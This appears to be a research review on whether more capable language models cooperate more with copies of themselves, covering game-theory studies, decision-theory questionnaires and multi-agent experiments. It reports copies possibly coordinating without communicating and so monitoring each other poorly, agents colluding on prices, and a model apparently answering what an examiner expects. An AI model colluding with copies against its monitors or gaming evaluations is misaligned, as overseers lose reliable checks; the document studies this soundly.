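A model can cooperate more with its copy than with strangers even if it doesn't recognise the copy. If it opens with cooperation and returns what it receives, its copy will do the same, whereas many strangers will start by defecting. A model that always defects gains nothing from meeting its copy.

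Small differences in how reliably a model returns cooperation can grow quickly over repeated moves. Suppose two runs both start by cooperating, and each then responds to the other's last move at the rates Affonso measured for Opus 4.6 or Haiku 4.5. The table shows the percentage chance that each run cooperates.

| Round | Two runs with Opus 4.6's rates | Two runs with Haiku 4.5's rates |
|---|---|---|
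| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 93 | 69 |
| 5 | 76 | 28 |
| 10 | 59 | 15 |
| Average of all ten | 76 | 37 |

This is a projection from play with other partners, and it pools ten different games. None of the large Claude models in the study played with a copy. Still, it suggests that a stronger model could cooperate much more with its copy simply because it reciprocates cooperative moves more often, even if it has no view about copies.

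The last round is a better test of willingness because a defection there can't be punished later. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1 dropped from 47% to 1.5%. These models take only the first step of backward induction, which scores well if the partner doesn't think ahead. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated 57% and 59% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that these two models may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction here.

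### One round or many

Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 69% of Affonso's rounds and 32% of the final rounds. But in the one-shot games in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it nearly always defected, as did every other recent model tested.

The instructions probably explain much of this. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. Affonso's sample prompt gives the model the payoffs and a choice to make but no goal, so the model is free to weigh fairness. The last round of a long game also isn't quite a one-shot game, because a model may reciprocate its partner's cooperation over the previous nine rounds, or may simply repeat its own earlier choices.

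The study used the Prisoner's Dilemma; a three-player common-pot game; a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return; and a game in which two sellers can each gain by slightly undercutting the other. Only the oldest model, GPT-4o from 2024, often cooperated without help. It did so about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the common-pot game.

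The researchers then let the models play repeatedly, appoint a mediator, or agree on contracts for payments that depended on what each player did. For mediation and contracts, every player proposed a scheme and the group voted. The table gives average payoffs, where 0 is what a player gets if everyone defects and 1 is what it gets if everyone cooperates.

| Model | One-shot game | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
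|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| All six models tested | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

These figures are payoffs, not rates of cooperation, so a model can exceed 1 by receiving payments from the others. GPT-4o was the most willing to cooperate without protection and had the lowest payoff in every column. When it could delegate to a mediator, it sometimes recognised that delegating was the dominant choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable". Claude scored low with contracts because it was sometimes too generous to partners that defected.

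The stronger models behaved much as the argument for designed cooperation predicts. They kept their points when nothing bound the other player, and they made better use of a binding mechanism when they had one. They mainly cited self-interest to explain both choices.

Repetition helped only when the partner stayed the same. When the models met a new partner every round and could see its record, they got no more than about a third of the way from mutual defection to full cooperation. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. A large group of copies may resemble this setting more than the repeated game, because the same two copies may never meet twice.

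### When successful models spread

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept moving to the models that earned the most. They started with equal shares of the six models and, over a thousand steps, increased the share of any model that earned more than average. Without a mechanism, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative models disappeared. With repetition it rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediation or contracts it rose to almost 1.

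As a model spreads, it meets its copies more often. If it makes up 80% of the population, on average four out of five of its partners are copies. The near-perfect scores at the end therefore come partly from games between copies, although the study doesn't report those games separately. They also show that selection for individual payoff can favour cooperation once the game rewards it. In the plain one-shot game, the same selection removes the cooperators before they have many copies to meet.

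### Reasoning and size

Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, as evidence that training models to reason makes them less cooperative and more inclined to free-ride. A free rider takes its share of what others contribute and contributes nothing. Yadav and colleagues found that o3 withheld information it could have sent without penalty, which fits this pattern.

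The newer results don't show this gap, because recent models defected in the one-shot games with or without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models, so a model can learn their habits without reasoning itself.

Affonso's study includes three pairs of models that differ mainly in whether the model reasons at length. Reasoning lowered cooperation from 39.8% to 39.3% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5% to 26.5% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated more than its ordinary model, V3 (36.6% against 31.0%). In all three pairs, the reasoning version did better on tests of thinking ahead but was not much more or less cooperative. These results cover only repeated games in which nobody told the models to maximise their points.

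A much larger tournament points towards more cooperation. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma* describes about 10,000 repeated games among more than 100 models, in which the larger models of a series consistently defected less than the smaller ones. How often a model defected was only loosely related to whether it won. GLM-4.5 cooperated a great deal and still finished in the top fifteen, often by talking its opponent into a draw. The summary gives no rates by size, so we can't tell how large the effect is. The games were also between different models rather than copies of the same one.

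Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in the number of rounds. A capable player that wants points should defect in a one-shot game with a stranger and cooperate for most of a long game. In the standard version of Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5. The table shows what a player would score over ten rounds against tit for tat.

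| Plan | First nine rounds | Last round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Always cooperate | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Cooperate, then defect in the last round | 27 | 5 | 32 |

Constant defection loses GPT-5 Mini 16 to 18 points against a partner of this kind, so skilled selfishness can't explain it. It looks more like a rule learned from one-shot games and applied where it doesn't fit, perhaps because the model was trained on tasks that involved no other agents, although Affonso's data can't confirm that.

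"Stronger" also means different things in different studies. The tournament compares models of different sizes within a series, which presumably had similar training. A comparison of GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reflects every change OpenAI made to its training between the two. Size might make models more cooperative while changes in training make them less so. Affonso interprets the results for OpenAI's models this way, but GPT-5.3, a large model that cooperated only 23% of the time, doesn't fit this explanation well.

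### What models think a rational agent should do

The models in these games were not told that their partners were copies, so the results are of little use for studying evidential reasoning. Researchers have also asked models directly about problems where decision theories disagree. The best known is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot affect a prediction that has already been made. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is good evidence that it contains the $1 million.

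Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about such problems in 2024. Some test whether a model understands what a given theory recommends, and others test its attitude, meaning what it would do itself. Models that understood the theories better were more likely to side with evidential decision theory (EDT). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, confirms this for the company's recent models. Letting a model think for longer also improved its understanding and made it more likely to side with EDT.

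By August 2026, understanding correlated with rejecting the causal answers at 0.97 among Anthropic's models and at about 0.55 among OpenAI's. For Anthropic's leading models, release date predicted the attitude just as well, so the cause could be anything that changed steadily from one release to the next, including the amount of writing about decision theory in the training data.

EDT may also be the wrong name for what the stronger models prefer. Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory (FDT) or a close relative would recommend. In 90, it concluded that FDT and EDT recommended the same option, and it always chose that option. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT recommended the same option as CDT instead, and it chose that option in 10.

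One of the twelve was a blackmail problem. A perfect predictor sends an agent a letter demanding $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. A scandal costs the agent $150 million. Once the letter arrives, paying is good news because it means there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. Mythos 5 refused. If scandals happen 10% of the time, an agent disposed to pay loses $100 million whenever there is no scandal and $150 million whenever there is one, an average of $105 million. An agent disposed to refuse loses $150 million when there is a scandal and nothing otherwise, an average of $15 million.

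The difference between EDT and FDT can matter when an agent faces a different program that merely tends to make the same moves, though not when it faces an exact copy. If stronger models are moving towards FDT, they may become more selective about which near-copies they cooperate with.

### From attitudes to moves

Anthropic runs these tests because models that lean towards evidential decision theory (EDT) might cooperate with each other without communicating, which would make them worse at monitoring their own copies. However, nobody seems to have checked whether the models with the most evidential attitudes also cooperate most with real copies.

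The rise in evidential answers among stronger models might partly reflect skill at guessing the expected answer. A stronger model knows more of the decision theory literature and is better at working out what a question is for. In the blackmail problem, Mythos 5 named the paper the puzzle came from, recalled which answer that paper defends, and concluded "The expected answer: No." It may have been reporting what it thought an examiner would want.

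Behaviour between copies doesn't clearly match the answers either. Anthropic had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could talk. They all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. Being alike made their moves match, as Hofstadter argued it should, but they matched on defection rather than cooperation. In a pricing game, by contrast, three to eight agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic doesn't break down either result by model, so it isn't possible to compare the moves with the attitudes.

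One would expect a model's stated views on decision theory to have some connection to how it acts. The models that cooperated at high similarity scores in Kundu and colleagues' experiments gave superrational reasons for it, and when Kimi K2.6 learned in training to defect against its twin, its stated views also shifted towards CDT. These results link a model's moves to its reasons within one kind of prompt, but they don't show that a model that favours evidential decision theory will act on that view halfway through a repair job, when nobody has mentioned decision theory.

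The one-shot defections that Tewolde and colleagues found also don't count against evidential attitudes. A follower of EDT has no reason to cooperate with a stranger whose choice is uncorrelated with its own, and the prompts didn't say how alike the players were.

### Groups that share a goal

Stronger models might work better with their copies even if they are no more willing to make sacrifices for them. Anthropic tested this by giving four agents different sets of facts and having them choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these private facts favoured the better one.

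Suppose, for example, that everyone knows three good things about the first candidate, and each of four agents knows a different good thing about the second. Each agent alone counts three points for the first candidate and one for the second. If they shared what they knew, they would count three for the first and four for the second. No agent gains by withholding information, so the result depends only on their ability.

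Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached a majority for the better option in about 85% of 400 trials, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. Four agents choosing by coin toss would do so 31% of the time, so most of the groups did about as well as chance or worse. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, with every model. Agents running on the weaker models could weigh the evidence, but they either didn't share it or gave way to the apparent consensus.

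This result is the clearest sign that a stronger model can work better with its copies, because the single agent provides a baseline for individual skill. It doesn't show that being copies helped, because all the agents in each group shared a model. A mixed group might have done better, since four copies that see the same misleading facts are likely to make the same first guess.

Anthropic also tested whether the models could tell when to distrust a source. An agent chose routes based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted accurate reports. When that scout lied most often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with about 62% for the Sonnet models. An agent that shares facts freely with its copies also has to notice when one of them is wrong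 or isn't a copy at all, and the stronger model was better at both sharing facts and noticing unreliable sources.

### Eighty agents and one game

In another experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game together. Anthropic compared five models and tracked how many of the agents' proposed changes made it into the shared code. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but both completed few because the changes often clashed and the agents then abandoned them. Larger groups did worse, and the drop was steepest for these two older models.

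Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but they did it by hardly touching each other's files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent of the five, both worked on shared files and got its changes accepted. The finished games were bad whichever model built them. Telling the agents which teams to form, or putting one of them in charge, made little difference.

The newer models clearly avoided conflict better. Whether they cooperated better depends on what counts as cooperation. Keeping to one's own files is a sensible way to divide work, which identical agents often find difficult. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their separate lines of work exactly the same name. But agents that never touch each other's files can't correct each other's mistakes.

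A group's total output is an even less reliable guide to how well its members cooperate. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in fifteen software projects. The Mythos Preview group found 266 flaws and the Opus 4.8 group found 41. Mythos Preview agents working separately found 21 while using about a quarter as much text, so the group found about three times as many for the same amount of text. However, the separate agents had been told to search only the core of each project, and about half of the group's finds lay outside it. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable when only flaws in the core are counted. The Mythos group's lead over the Opus group may therefore reflect better individual searchers more than better teamwork.

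The same caution applies to Paliskara and colleagues' results on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The Opus 5 teams did better than the Sonnet 5 teams, but in most settings a single Opus 5 agent serving everyone also did better than a single Sonnet 5 agent. The table divides each team's score by the score of a single agent running the same model.

| Setting | Opus 5 team, as a share of one Opus 5 agent | Sonnet 5 team, as a share of one Sonnet 5 agent |
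|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 47% | 38% |
| Software release | 88% | 84% |
| Clinic | 85% | 88% |

By this measure, the stronger model works slightly better with its copies in two settings and slightly worse in the third. Most of its advantage comes from being better at the task itself.

### Real copies with something to lose

The closest to a direct test is an Anthropic experiment in which copies of a model had to rewrite the same software in different languages, and a truce could mean abandoning their own users' requests. In 120 runs with each model, Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of conflicts unresolved.

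This suggests that newer Claude models make peace with their copies more readily. Anthropic thinks the older ones failed because they didn't consider what the other agents were trying to do. But the models differ in training as well as capability, and a Mythos 5 agent might make peace just as readily with a Gemini agent. Sinishaw and colleagues had models of various sizes play one-shot games against real copies of themselves and found no clear trend with size, but those models also came from different families with different training.

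None of these studies varies only a model's capability while having it play against real copies of itself with something at stake. Kundu and colleagues came close to varying capability alone when they gave Gemini more time to reason. This made Gemini respond more sharply to the similarity score, but it did not make it more cooperative overall. However, the payoffs were only points in a prompt, and more reasoning time is only one way to make a model more capable.

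A better experiment could use the two runs with their spare hours. Researchers would train several sizes of one model on the same data and rewards, and give each run a repair job that would go worse if the run gave its hour away. Half the runs would face a copy, and the other half would face a different model that matched the copy in how often it had cooperated in the past and how closely its choices were linked to the run's own. If the larger sizes gave their hours away more often in both halves, strength would be making models more cooperative in general. If they did so only with copies, that would be the first good evidence that strong models treat a copy as special.
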